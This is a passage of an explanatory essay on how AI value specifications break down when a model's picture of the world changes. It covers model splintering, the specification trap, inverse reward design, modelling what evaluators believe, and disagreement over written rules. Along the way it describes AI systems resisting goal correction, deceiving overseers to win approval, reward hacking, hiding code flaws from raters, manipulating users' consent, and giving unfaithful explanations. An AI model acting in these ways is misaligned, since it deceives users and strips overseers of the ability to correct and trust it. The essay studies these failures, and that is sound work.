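| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved because the agent can see when it is at an end, so the ends of the two corridors match almost perfectly. A goal about one of the middle cells becomes imprecise because those cells all look alike.

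In the old corridor, the cell at the right end was also the cell three steps from the left end. In the new corridor, the right end is cell 5 and the cell three steps from the left end is cell 4. De Blanc thinks the right end is the most plausible target, but he allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might stop one step short. The old utility function can't determine which target is right, because it records only that the fourth cell was worth 1. The map can't either, since it depends on the structure of the two models and not on why anyone wanted the agent there. The translated goal is wrong if, for example, the programmers wanted the agent under a lamp three steps from the left wall.

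De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and it would take too much computation for large models.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. It happens when the features or concepts in which someone defined a goal work in one model of the world but break down in the move to another. One of his examples from physics is the move from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation. For one mole of gas, the two are

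pV = RT

(p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Here p is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. The first equation is the same for all gases, while a and b in the second differ from gas to gas. At 300 kelvin in a one-litre vessel, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres for any gas. The van der Waals equation gives about 24.3 for nitrogen and 22.1 for carbon dioxide. A single state in the first model becomes many in the second, so a rule about "gas at this volume and temperature" may now need a separate version for each gas.

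Moral concepts can splinter as well. A European gentleman's honour once included keeping his word and answering an insult with a duel. Someone who keeps every promise but refuses to duel fits only half of the concept, so telling people to "act honourably" no longer settles what they should do. Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* compare moral outlooks based on honour, shame, guilt, law, religion and utility. These outlooks agree on many conclusions but reach them from concepts that are hard to compare.

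The slides also give the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia at once. When Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s, these loyalties conflicted, and the person's words and actions in the 1980s might not have shown which loyalty they would put first.

Armstrong represents a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution Q over the environments. A relation r connects the environments of an old model to those of a new one, and it must satisfy

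Q_old(E) ≤ Q_new(r(E))

for any set E of old environments whose probability the models define, with a matching condition in the other direction. Suppose the old model says that 30% of men are honourable. The new model says that 25% keep their word and duel, and 5% keep their word but refuse to duel. If r connects "honourable" to both groups, the condition holds, because 25% + 5% = 30%. But whoever chose that relation has already decided that refusing to duel is compatible with honour. The probabilities can show that the old and new descriptions fit together, but they don't tell us whether to go on praising the 5%.

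Armstrong admits that the formalism is incomplete. Neither features nor improvements to the probabilities fit into it well, which makes changes of model hard to follow.

### The specification trap

De Blanc's agent learns something new about a world that stays the same, whereas Austin Spizzirri is more concerned with AI systems that change the world they were built for. In *The Specification Trap* (2025, revised April 2026), he argues that no fixed statement of values, whether a reward model, a utility function or a written constitution, is enough to keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and acts more independently.

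He gives three reasons. First, facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Second, values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, so no single score can represent them all. Third, any fixed encoding of values will fit poorly with the new situations that the system's own operation creates. He calls this the extended frame problem.

These problems are hard to solve together because the usual solution to each depends on something that another problem removes. For example, developers can handle conflicting values by giving a system several objectives instead of one. But this requires the objectives to keep their meaning, and the third problem is that they won't.

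Spizzirri illustrates the third problem with two cases. In one, developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to write clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparency" could now mean giving a clear explanation or giving a faithful one, and the original training provides no way to distinguish between them.

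In the other case, developers train an assistant to get a user's consent, by which they mean explicit approval, before it takes any important action. The assistant becomes part of the user's daily life and builds an emotional rapport, because trusting users are easier to assist. The user now approves things they would never have approved without the relationship. The assistant still gets explicit approval, but that approval no longer reflects a free decision as it used to.

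### Is this more than distribution shift?

Spizzirri says that a change in a concept's meaning differs in kind from distribution shift. Developers can detect a shift in the statistics and retrain on new data. But if the concepts have changed meaning, he argues, new ratings won't help, because raters express them in the old vocabulary.

The transparency case doesn't obviously support this. In the original training data, clear explanations were also faithful, or the raters assumed so. The data therefore fit two possible targets, as with honesty and pleasing tone in the earlier example, and deployment produced the cases that separate them. The distinction between clear and faithful explanations isn't new either, since psychologists had documented people giving sincere but false explanations of their own choices decades before chatbots existed. Similarly, in the case of consent, nineteenth-century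 English courts were already setting aside gifts made under the "undue influence" of someone the giver trusted.

Spizzirri also says that "helpfulness" is a different concept in a world full of AI-generated misinformation. But what helps people can change while the meaning of "helpful" stays the same, just as a heavy coat is helpful in January but not in July. He describes reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good, as the extended frame problem in action. Reward hacking seems to count against his view, since an answer that scores well by citing an invented clinical trial is dishonest by the standard developers had in mind from the start.

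In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, the host asks Armstrong whether arriving in a slightly unfamiliar place is the same sort of thing as learning new laws of physics. Armstrong replies that "all of these are on a continuum", and that his formalism covers the smallest changes as well as changes of ontology.

A continuum of causes can still contain differences that matter in practice. Suppose a reward model reads only the text of an explanation. If a faithful and an unfaithful explanation use the same words, the reward model must give them the same score. Even if raters labeled every explanation correctly and 70% of those with a certain wording were faithful, the reward model could at best assign each of them a 70% chance of being faithful. More labels of the same kind would only make that figure more precise. To tell the two kinds apart, developers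 would have to give the reward model a new input, such as a measurement of what happened inside the system as it produced its answer. By contrast, new comparisons are enough to separate honesty from a pleasing tone if the reward model can already detect both.

More data can also fail because people haven't decided what they want. Raters who know all the facts may still disagree about whether a lonely user who trusts an assistant has freely consented to its plan. New ratings would then record the disagreement without resolving it. This case is the closest to what Spizzirri describes. But the problem arises only if people have no answer to give, which may or may not be true after the world changes.

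So the remedy may be new comparisons, a new input or a decision by people about what the concept should cover. Spizzirri's argument is strongest where people need to make a decision, but he hasn't shown that all his examples are of that kind, or that retraining fails in general. He objects that retraining "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", since the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. That is true, but the harm depends on how quickly the target goes out of date and how hard the system pursues it in the meantime.

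Spizzirri calls his prediction "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty", and concedes that some fixed specification nobody has thought of might avoid all three problems. He restricts the claim to autonomous systems, and accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. As evidence he cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, in which leading models pursued misaligned objectives once they had tools and could act over many steps. That study supports the view that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new settings, but it doesn't show that any concept changed its meaning. Spizzirri also admits that his alternative, a system whose values and concepts keep developing through interaction with people, may turn out to be a placeholder for a solution.

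### Why tables survived atomic physics

One objection to all these arguments is that most values come through changes of theory unharmed. When people learned that a table is mostly empty space between tiny particles, they did not stop wanting tables. The new physics explained why the table holds up a plate, so the old concept still picked out something in the new model. Even de Blanc's own example has a happy ending. Quantum physics defines temperature by how a system's entropy S changes with its energy E:

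1/T = ∂S/∂E

For an ordinary room, this agrees with the older definition, so nobody had to replace their thermostat.

The objection substantially weakens the worry that a better model of the world will leave human values without any meaning. It is also more plausible for today's language models than for the systems Wentworth and de Blanc imagined, because language models learn from human text and so pick up words like "depression", "table" and "honest" along with how people use them. The ghost case works only if most of a person's values rest on one belief, but most people who value honesty could give several reasons for it and would keep the value if one of those reasons failed.

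But tables are a favorable example. The concepts of honour, the four humours and a family's duty to its ancestors' ghosts survived less well, and people who had organized their lives around them had to decide what to keep. People who kept a value usually adjusted it as they learned, but a reward model stays the same unless someone retrains it. A language model may also represent a concept but have been trained to pursue something else, so having the concept of being well would not by itself stop it from coaching Ana's father to smile.

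The discovery of atoms changed what people believed about tables but not the tables themselves, whose shape, solidity and usefulness still occurred together. An assistant that wins a user's trust in order to get approval, however, changes the facts that made approval a good sign of a free decision. The table example is therefore good evidence that values can survive a new theory, but much weaker evidence that they will survive a system that keeps separating the features people relied on to recognize them.

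## How can a value concept be extended beyond its examples?

Several researchers have proposed that a system should treat its examples as imperfect evidence about its intended goal, not as the definition of that goal. The system could then identify new cases that the evidence doesn't settle, and ask a person or act cautiously in those cases. If the examples defined the goal, the goal couldn't be wrong, and the system could only sort new cases by whatever rule it happened to learn.

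### Goals as hypotheses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a version of this in 2001 and called it external reference semantics. He used "Friendliness" for the property of acting well towards people, and distinguished three things that a system could be trying to achieve:

1. whatever its internal symbol for Friendliness currently stands for
2. a fixed description, such as "fulfil people's requests and respect their wishes"
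3. something outside the system that this description approximates

A system with the first aim could succeed by changing what the symbol stands for. A system with the second aim has a reason to resist correction. If it has three goals and lets the programmers delete one, it will later pursue only the other two, so by its current goals it should refuse. For a system with the third aim, the programmers' request is a sign that the description was inaccurate, and accepting the correction helps it achieve its aim.

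Yudkowsky illustrated this with 100,000 equally likely possible worlds. In 90,000 of them, a certain action is Friendly. The table shows how often the programmers comment on the action.

| | Programmers approve | Programmers object | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Action is not Friendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmers approve, the probability that the action is Friendly rises from 90% to 99.86%. If they object, it falls to 0.1%. If they say nothing, it rises to 95.24%, because these programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones.

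These figures assume that the programmers approve only 1% of bad actions. If they approved half of them, their approval would raise the probability only to 72,000/77,000, or 93.5%, and a system that still assumed 1% would be far too confident. Yudkowsky also warned that a number is not a probability just because it is called one. If a system treats whatever changes its goals as correct by definition, it is in effect pursuing the programmers' approval, which it could get by deceiving them. So the proposal needs a model of how the programmers' words relate to the target, including when those words are wrong. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the system can't learn that model from observing the programmers without further assumptions.

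### Inverse reward design

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned a similar idea into an algorithm called inverse reward design. A designer writes a reward function, and the algorithm treats it as a clue to the one the designer wanted. It assumes that the designer had particular training environments in mind and tended to choose a reward that produces good behaviour there. The update rule is

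P(w\* | w, M) ∝ P(w\*) · e^(β·V(w, w\*)) / Z(w\*)

Here w\* is a candidate for the true reward, w is the written reward, and M is the training environment. V(w, w\*) is how much true reward an agent earns in M by optimizing w, and β measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Z(w\*) is the sum of e^(β·V) over all the rewards the designer could have written, which makes their probabilities sum to one.

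In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach some gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer doesn't think to penalize it. Then the robot meets lava on a new map. Suppose three candidates for the true reward function assign −10, 0 and +10 to a square of lava and are otherwise identical. Anything the robot could do on the training maps would earn the same reward under all three, so V and Z are the same for each candidate, and the update leaves the candidates' relative probabilities unchanged.

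Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the direct route crosses one square of lava and loses 2 points for other reasons, while the detour loses 5. If the three candidates are equally likely, lava is worth 0 on average, so the direct route looks better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for a bad case. If lava is worth −10, the direct route loses 12 points in total, so the robot takes the detour. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

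The drawback is that the robot would also avoid a bridge or harmless sand if neither appeared in training. Caution works best when a familiar alternative is available, as the detour was here.

The same reasoning applies to the three earlier reward models that fitted the same comparisons, with weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) for honesty and a pleasing tone. If a cautious chatbot rates each answer by the lowest of its three scores, an honest and pleasing answer gets 2, while a blunt truth and a pleasing falsehood both get 0. The chatbot will tell the truth pleasantly whenever it can, but if a patient's diagnosis can't be made pleasant, it has no reason to prefer the truth to a pleasing falsehood.

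### Generating rival targets

Inverse reward design needs a set of candidate rewards to start from. Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation is mainly about how a system could produce good candidates by itself. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define the term as extending a concept to a new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They propose it as a remedy for model splintering.

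One example used to explain concept extrapolation is a medical system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. It was therefore useless for finding patients who still needed treatment. Under concept extrapolation, the system would produce two classifiers, one for collapsed lungs and one for chest drains, and find out which its developers wanted. An X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung would be enough to determine this, because the two classifiers would disagree on it.

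Deciding which candidates to produce is harder. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes training images that show one handwritten digit above another. Images with two zeros are labeled "zero", and images with two ones are labeled "one". People see two possible rules, one about the top digit and one about the bottom. But the upper left curve of the top zero also predicts the label, as does every other piece of either digit, so hundreds of rules fit the data.

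Armstrong suggests using unlabelled images to narrow down the candidate features. If the system finds many images with a zero above a one, it should treat the top and bottom as separate candidates. If it instead finds digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should separate those. The system can learn from unlabelled images which features no longer occur together, but not which of them the developers wanted.

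Researchers have tested some of this in simple settings. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a set of images in which smiling faces have "happy" written on them and other faces have "sad", and challenged other researchers to separate the expression from the word. *CoinRun* (2023), the source of the earlier success rates for ordinary agents, also tested an agent built on concept extrapolation. This agent reached the coin more often than the standard agent, without any reward information from the new levels. The result is encouraging, but the game has few features that matter, and the researchers knew in advance which two they wanted to separate. It is therefore weak evidence that a system could generate "honest" and "sounds honest" as separate candidates.

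### Dividing resources between candidates

Once a system has its candidates, it can ask a person to choose or look for a compromise. In Armstrong's example, developers train a system on videos of happy people. They want it to make people happy (R1), but the data also fit the goal of making videos of happy people (R2). One compromise is to maximize

R = log R1 + log R2

Suppose the system has 100 units of resources. It spends x on people and the rest on videos, and each unit produces one unit of the corresponding reward. It then maximizes

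log x + log(100 − x)

The maximum is where 1/x = 1/(100 − x), so x = 50. Half the resources go to the intended target and half to videos that nobody wanted.

This is still much better than following R2 alone, which would leave nothing for people. Adding R1 and R2 wouldn't protect people either, since every split totals 100. The logarithm makes the first few units spent on a candidate much more valuable than later ones, and log x falls without limit as x approaches zero, so no candidate is left with nothing. The split also doesn't depend on the scale of each reward. If R1 were a thousand times smaller, its logarithm would only shift by a constant.

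But silly candidates get the same protection. With ten equally weighted candidates, the intended target gets only 10 units. Evidence can increase its share. For example, if the system gives R1 a weight of 0.9 and R2 a weight of 0.1, people get 90 units. But if the intended target is missing from the list, the formula guarantees it nothing.

The compromise also fails when candidates are directly opposed. Suppose the system has to decide how many of 100 people to make happy, and R2 rewards making the others unhappy. The formula is the same as before, so the system makes 50 people happy and 50 unhappy. Armstrong acknowledges this failure and calls the method "more a placeholder than a full method".

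He also describes asking people as a stopgap for current systems, which are much less capable than the people supervising them. A developer can look at two X-rays and choose between them. It would be much harder to choose between two abstract concepts that a system uses to plan an economy, especially if they differ only in situations nobody has imagined. The system would have to explain the difference, and the developer would have to trust its explanation.

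### What did the person understand?

A system can also misread its examples because it misunderstands the people who provided them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she thinks all the buildings are locked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she likes it better.

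The standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world. Rane and colleagues infer the reward R together with the person's simplified picture of the world, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Alice prefers the bakery and, independently, a 50% chance that she knows about the unlocked buildings. She always goes to her favorite place if she thinks she can reach it. After she goes to the restaurant, we can exclude only the possibility that she prefers the bakery and knows the way in. She prefers the bakery in one of the three equally likely possibilities left, so the probability that she prefers it is 1/3, whereas it would be 0 if we assumed that she knew about the buildings. Now suppose she goes to the bakery in another neighborhood, where it is on the street. The joint method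 concludes that she prefers the bakery, while a method that ignores her beliefs has to treat one of the two trips as a mistake.

Rane and colleagues tested this in three simulated mazes. In one case, a character doesn't know about the shortcuts in the mazes. Without them, she can reach the goal she prefers in only one maze, so she goes to the other goal in the remaining two. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% inferred the right preference in this case, and at least 98% did in the three easier cases.

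Across the four cases, people's average answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's. With only four data points, these correlations are weak evidence about how closely either method resembles human reasoning. The instructions also told participants that some characters might not notice the shortcuts, and the researchers programmed the same possibility into the joint method, so neither the participants nor the method had to discover what the character had misunderstood. Rane and colleagues accept that a real setting has countless features a person might overlook, and that a hand-written list of them would not be enough.

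They also show how much could go wrong. The loss from ignoring a person's picture of the world is at most

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · D

where R_max is the size of the largest reward, D is the largest gap between the real and imagined effects of an action, and γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 the first factor is 90 times R_max, and with γ = 0.99 it is 9,900 times. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't tell us how large the loss usually is.

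### What evaluators believe about an answer

A rater who believes that an invented clinical trial is real is in Alice's position. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour and using those beliefs to interpret their feedback. They are concerned, for example, about code with a security flaw that the evaluator doesn't notice.

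Suppose an evaluator values working code at 3 points and a security flaw at −5. A program's real value depends on its actual features, but she rates it by the features she believes it has.

| Program | What she believes | Her rating | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, no flaw | Works, no flaw | 3 | 3 |
| Works, obvious flaw | Works, has a flaw | −2 | −2 |
| Works, hidden flaw | Works, no flaw | 3 | −2 |

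If the learner assumes the rater noticed every flaw, her ratings seem contradictory, because a flaw seems to lower the rating by 5 points in the second program and by nothing in the third. The least-squares estimate is then 2.5 points. A more flexible learner could fit the ratings perfectly by penalizing only obvious flaws, but this would teach a coding assistant to hide them. If the learner knows what the rater believed, it can infer from the second program that a flaw reduces a program's value by 5, and then correctly value the third program at −2, even though she rated it 3.

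This works only because she noticed one of the flaws. If she had missed them all, no rating would depend on how much she minds flaws, and a value of −5, 0 or +5 would fit the ratings equally well. In general, even if we know exactly what the evaluator believed, ambiguity remains if a change in her values would alter the real value of some output but leave every rating the same.

The method also needs information about those beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large pretrained model, adapted to mimic the evaluator. They show that the model need not match her beliefs exactly, as long as its features are rich enough to express them. They have not tested the proposal. To apply it to an invented trial, the system would need to represent both that the trial never happened and that the rater thinks it did.

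A system that models raters' beliefs can also wrongly dismiss ratings it should accept by attributing them to false beliefs. For example, if it wrongly infers that raters dislike its medical advice only because they misunderstand the evidence, it will ignore their corrections. Developers would need to check its account of what raters believe, perhaps by asking the raters, before letting it overrule their ratings.

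### Is the intended target among the candidates?

Armstrong thinks that getting the right concept among a system's candidates is a bigger challenge than choosing it from them. If a system has narrowed the candidates to happy people and videos of happy people, he says, most of the problem is already solved. He is fairly optimistic that a system could get that far. Videos fit the training data best, but any system with a good model of the world will also have some representation of the people in them, and happy people explain the data much better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proved.

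The argument is plausible for happiness because the people in the videos help cause what the camera records. It is weaker for values such as fairness, which do not cause a recording in the same way, and for targets that people haven't yet worked out.

A long list of candidates can include some that fit the same past behaviour but later conflict. AXRP host Daniel Filan gave an example using Bitcoin's public record of transactions (the blockchain), which keeps getting longer. Suppose someone has always wanted more money in their bank account. Their behaviour also fits wanting more money until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and less after that. The two candidates are exactly opposed from then on, so a system can't compromise between them. The blockchain reaches a new length almost every day, so a system could generate a candidate like this for any value at any time.

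Armstrong replies that a system should ignore candidates that reverse a value for no reason, just as scientists ignore grue. For every such candidate, another doubles the value, so they tend to cancel out. Filan points out that averaging a value with its opposite gives zero, so the system would place no value on money. Armstrong then appeals to simplicity, to the absence of such reversals elsewhere in human values, and to people's preferences about their own preferences. Most people, if asked, would say they don't want their values to reverse when the blockchain grows.

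This reply is sensible, but as Armstrong acknowledges, it relies on assumptions that the examples don't supply. He suggests that designers could add a rule against arbitrary reversals. Designers can do this for reversals, which everyone rejects, but they have no comparable rule for cases where sensible people disagree about how to extend a concept.

### A method that never makes a wrong extension

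Suppose, though, that someone did find a method for extending concepts that never went wrong. *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification* argues that such a method would be too powerful to be believable. The argument concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault after a complicated security operation. People can answer correctly in a set of easy cases, and the method learns from those. It has to meet two requirements:

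- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- Generalization: it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

A method without the first property could guess at random, and one without the second could memorize the easy cases and answer "no" to everything else.

But the safety requirement guarantees that any new "yes" is correct, so we can add that case to the training data and run the method again. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases, the diamond is safe in 600 of them, and people can recognize 100 of those. Each round adds at least one more, so after at most 500 rounds the method identifies all 600 safe cases, with no false positives. This assumes that researchers can always train a network whose internal computations contain what the next round needs.

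For a question about values, the oracle would know how to extend "honest" or "healthy" to situations that no human has ever understood. It is hard to see where that knowledge could have come from. The post does not claim a contradiction, and it reports an unsuccessful search for a formal proof of impossibility. In principle, the easy cases could already contain enough information, and the repeated rounds would only extract it.

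One of several objections from the post's readers is that the steps might never make much progress if there are infinitely many cases. For example, a method for judging whether essays are about astrology could meet the second requirement in every round by accepting a copy of an already approved essay with one more blank space at the end. It might never judge a genuinely new essay. The writers accept this and suggest requiring the method to solve some percentage of the remaining cases instead.

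Another objection is that no real method is certain. If each round has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 500 are right is about 0.7%. A method that tracked its growing uncertainty would stop long before it became an oracle. The argument therefore seems to give engineers no reason to doubt that a method can extend a concept some distance with declining confidence. It does count against a method that trusts its own extrapolations as much as the original examples, which is roughly what happens when developers train a new reward model on the scores of an old one.

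A system might also answer "unclear" and avoid plans that lead to unclear cases. If it could protect a diamond without taking it apart atom by atom and rebuilding it, it would not need to know whether the rebuilt diamond is the same one. The system would not be an oracle that can settle every case, but it would keep much of the practical benefit.

### Which extensions are legitimate?

A system can answer "unclear" in the right places only if it recognizes when it has extended a concept too far. In the discussion of *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification*, one of its writers describes a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ looks normal, but the dog starves because its molecules now have the wrong orientation to digest any food on Earth. Moving the dog or turning it around would have done no harm. Mirroring a diamond would also be harmless, because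 it wouldn't change anything we value in the diamond. So the geometry of a change doesn't determine whether "healthy" or "intact" can safely be extended across it. The system would also need to know what people value in dogs and diamonds, which is what the examples were supposed to teach it.

Preserving a concept's meaning is not enough of a guide either. Franklin and colleagues describe how doctors once defined death as the heart stopping. A police robot using that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Once a patient's heart could stop without permanent loss of consciousness, people generally moved to a definition based on brain death, and they may have to change it again if doctors learn to repair brains. Most people think this extension kept what mattered about the old concept. But "the heart has stopped" was the part that everyone had written down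 and could measure, so a system that stuck closely to past usage could have kept only that part.

Armstrong's favorite moral example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He regards this as a successful extension, although it seems to contradict what the phrase's writers intended. Most of them would have said no if asked in 1776 whether their principle gave women the vote, so a system that deferred to them would have rejected an extension that almost everyone now accepts. But a system that could overrule them would need another standard for telling this extension from a corruption of the principle, and the original examples of equality do not contain one.

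## What is lost when values are written down as descriptions?

The Declaration of Independence could have prevented the later dispute about votes for women by stating whether "all men are created equal" included women. Designers can likewise write down what they want instead of leaving a system to generalize from examples. But a written statement also leaves things out. One example is the earlier one-line specification of honesty: "State only what you have good reason to believe, and do not try to create a false impression."

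- Its terms are vague. If one small trial suggests that an herbal tea lowers blood pressure, the specification doesn't settle whether that is a good reason to believe it.
- It can conflict with other principles. A chatbot that must also avoid distressing users can't fully satisfy both when a patient asks about a terminal diagnosis.
- It doesn't cover every choice. When two answers are equally honest, it gives no reason to prefer either.
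- Its authors know more than they wrote. An experienced doctor may notice that a true answer is evasive without being able to write a test that would catch the next evasive answer.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of a vague rule, one that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart held that general words have a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones, and he called this feature of rules open texture. If a town council defined a vehicle as anything with a motor, the rule would allow bicycles, but it would also ban electric wheelchairs and allow horse-drawn carts. If the council then made an exception for medical devices, someone would have to decide what counts as a medical device.

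*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites Hart's two reasons why rules for the future are hard to write: "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". A council that bans vehicles from a park may not know that electric toy cars will exist. Even if it does, it still has to decide whether children's fun matters more than a quiet park. Until it decides, it has no intention about toy cars for anyone to discover.

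The legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that even a rule's core cases can be doubtful. Suppose some veterans want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. The truck is clearly a vehicle, so the doubt comes from the rule's purpose, not its wording.

Vagueness also differs from ambiguity, as Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) explain in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. An ambiguous word has several separate meanings. For example, "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word such as "tall" has one meaning with no sharp boundary. A definition can remove an ambiguity by specifying one meaning, but that meaning may still be vague. A specification that bans only emotional harm leaves it unclear how upsetting an answer has to be to count as harmful.

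### Measuring disagreement over a rule

If a rule is unclear, reasonable people who apply it to the same case will sometimes reach different verdicts. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured this using a language model. They gave the model a rule and a real conversation between a user and a chatbot, and asked whether the chatbot's response complied. They repeated the question under 12 interpretive strategies, mostly adapted from the principles American courts use to read statutes. If a rule banned vehicles from a park and veterans wanted to display a truck there as a war memorial, a strategy that stays close to the words would keep the truck out. One that considers the rule's purpose would probably let it in.

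They scored the disagreement between the 12 verdicts by their entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y), summed over the possible verdicts y

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who gave verdict y. If all 12 agree, the entropy is 0. If they split 6–6, each verdict has a share of 1/2 and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two verdicts. A 9–3 split gives

−(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81

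Even a single dissenter gives 0.41, so the score rises quickly as agreement starts to break down.

He and colleagues started with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models. They chose the five rules with the highest entropy and had a second model rewrite them. In one version of the method, the second model proposed ten revisions at a time, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy and repeated the process. In the other, they trained the second model by reinforcement learning to lower the entropy while staying close to the original wording. The table shows the best revisions, slightly shortened, with their average entropy over 5,000 new conversations.

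| Original: the response must … | Entropy | Revised: the response must … | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain content that violates it | 0.051 |
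| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

Small wording changes therefore removed most of the disagreement. The first three revisions replace a duty to support something with a ban on violating it. This probably helps because many of the conversations have nothing to do with the rule. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it complies with the original rule, but it clearly complies with a ban on promoting torture.

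The revision may have changed the rule as well as clarifying it. A response that explains a torture technique without comment neither promotes nor opposes torture. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and most found no substantial change of meaning in the revisions shown above. But the measure would not detect such a change, because it records only whether the interpreters agree. The rule "every response complies" would have an entropy of 0, since interpreters would always give the same verdict. He et al. acknowledge that more consistent verdicts need not match what the rule's writer intended.

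### Telling judges how to read

The other approach leaves the rule unchanged and tells the judge how to interpret it. He and colleagues used five different language models as judges for this approach. Without such guidance, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. For a rule about recognizing a right to equality and another about wanting only humanity's benefit, at least one judge disagreed in over 85% of conversations.

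For the five rules that divided these judges most, the researchers then told all the judges to use the same strategy. Average entropy for each rule was highest, or nearly highest, when the judges had no guidance. Many strategies improved agreement on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

Permitting fewer strategies can raise entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it never does. If interpreters split 9–3 and a developer excludes six of the nine, the split becomes 3–3 and the entropy rises from 0.81 bits to 1. Requiring a single strategy removes disagreement about which strategy to use, but the judges may still apply it differently.

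The 12 strategies were also chosen ad hoc, as the researchers admit, and exploratory tests suggested that four of them captured most of the variation. The scores are therefore better for comparing two wordings of a rule than for measuring how unclear a rule is in absolute terms.

### A stress test of model specifications

Principles can conflict even when each one is perfectly clear. To find such conflicts, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely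 halve its IT costs. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favored one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied 300,000.

Twelve leading models of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). For each scenario, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores on each of the two values and used the larger one to measure disagreement. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 6 and the other six score 3. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

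Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in a specification using five OpenAI models, all trained to follow OpenAI's published model specification. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the specification and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind. Flagged answers are those the judges found non-compliant or unclear.

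| Scenarios | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In another comparison, the judges flagged all five models as noncompliant in 9.7% of the scenarios with the highest disagreement and 0.7% of those with the lowest. Zhang and colleagues interpret these cases as signs of a fault in the specification. If five models give very different answers and none complies, perhaps no answer could. In one of their examples, refusing a request violates the principle of assuming that users have good intentions, while granting it violates a safety principle.

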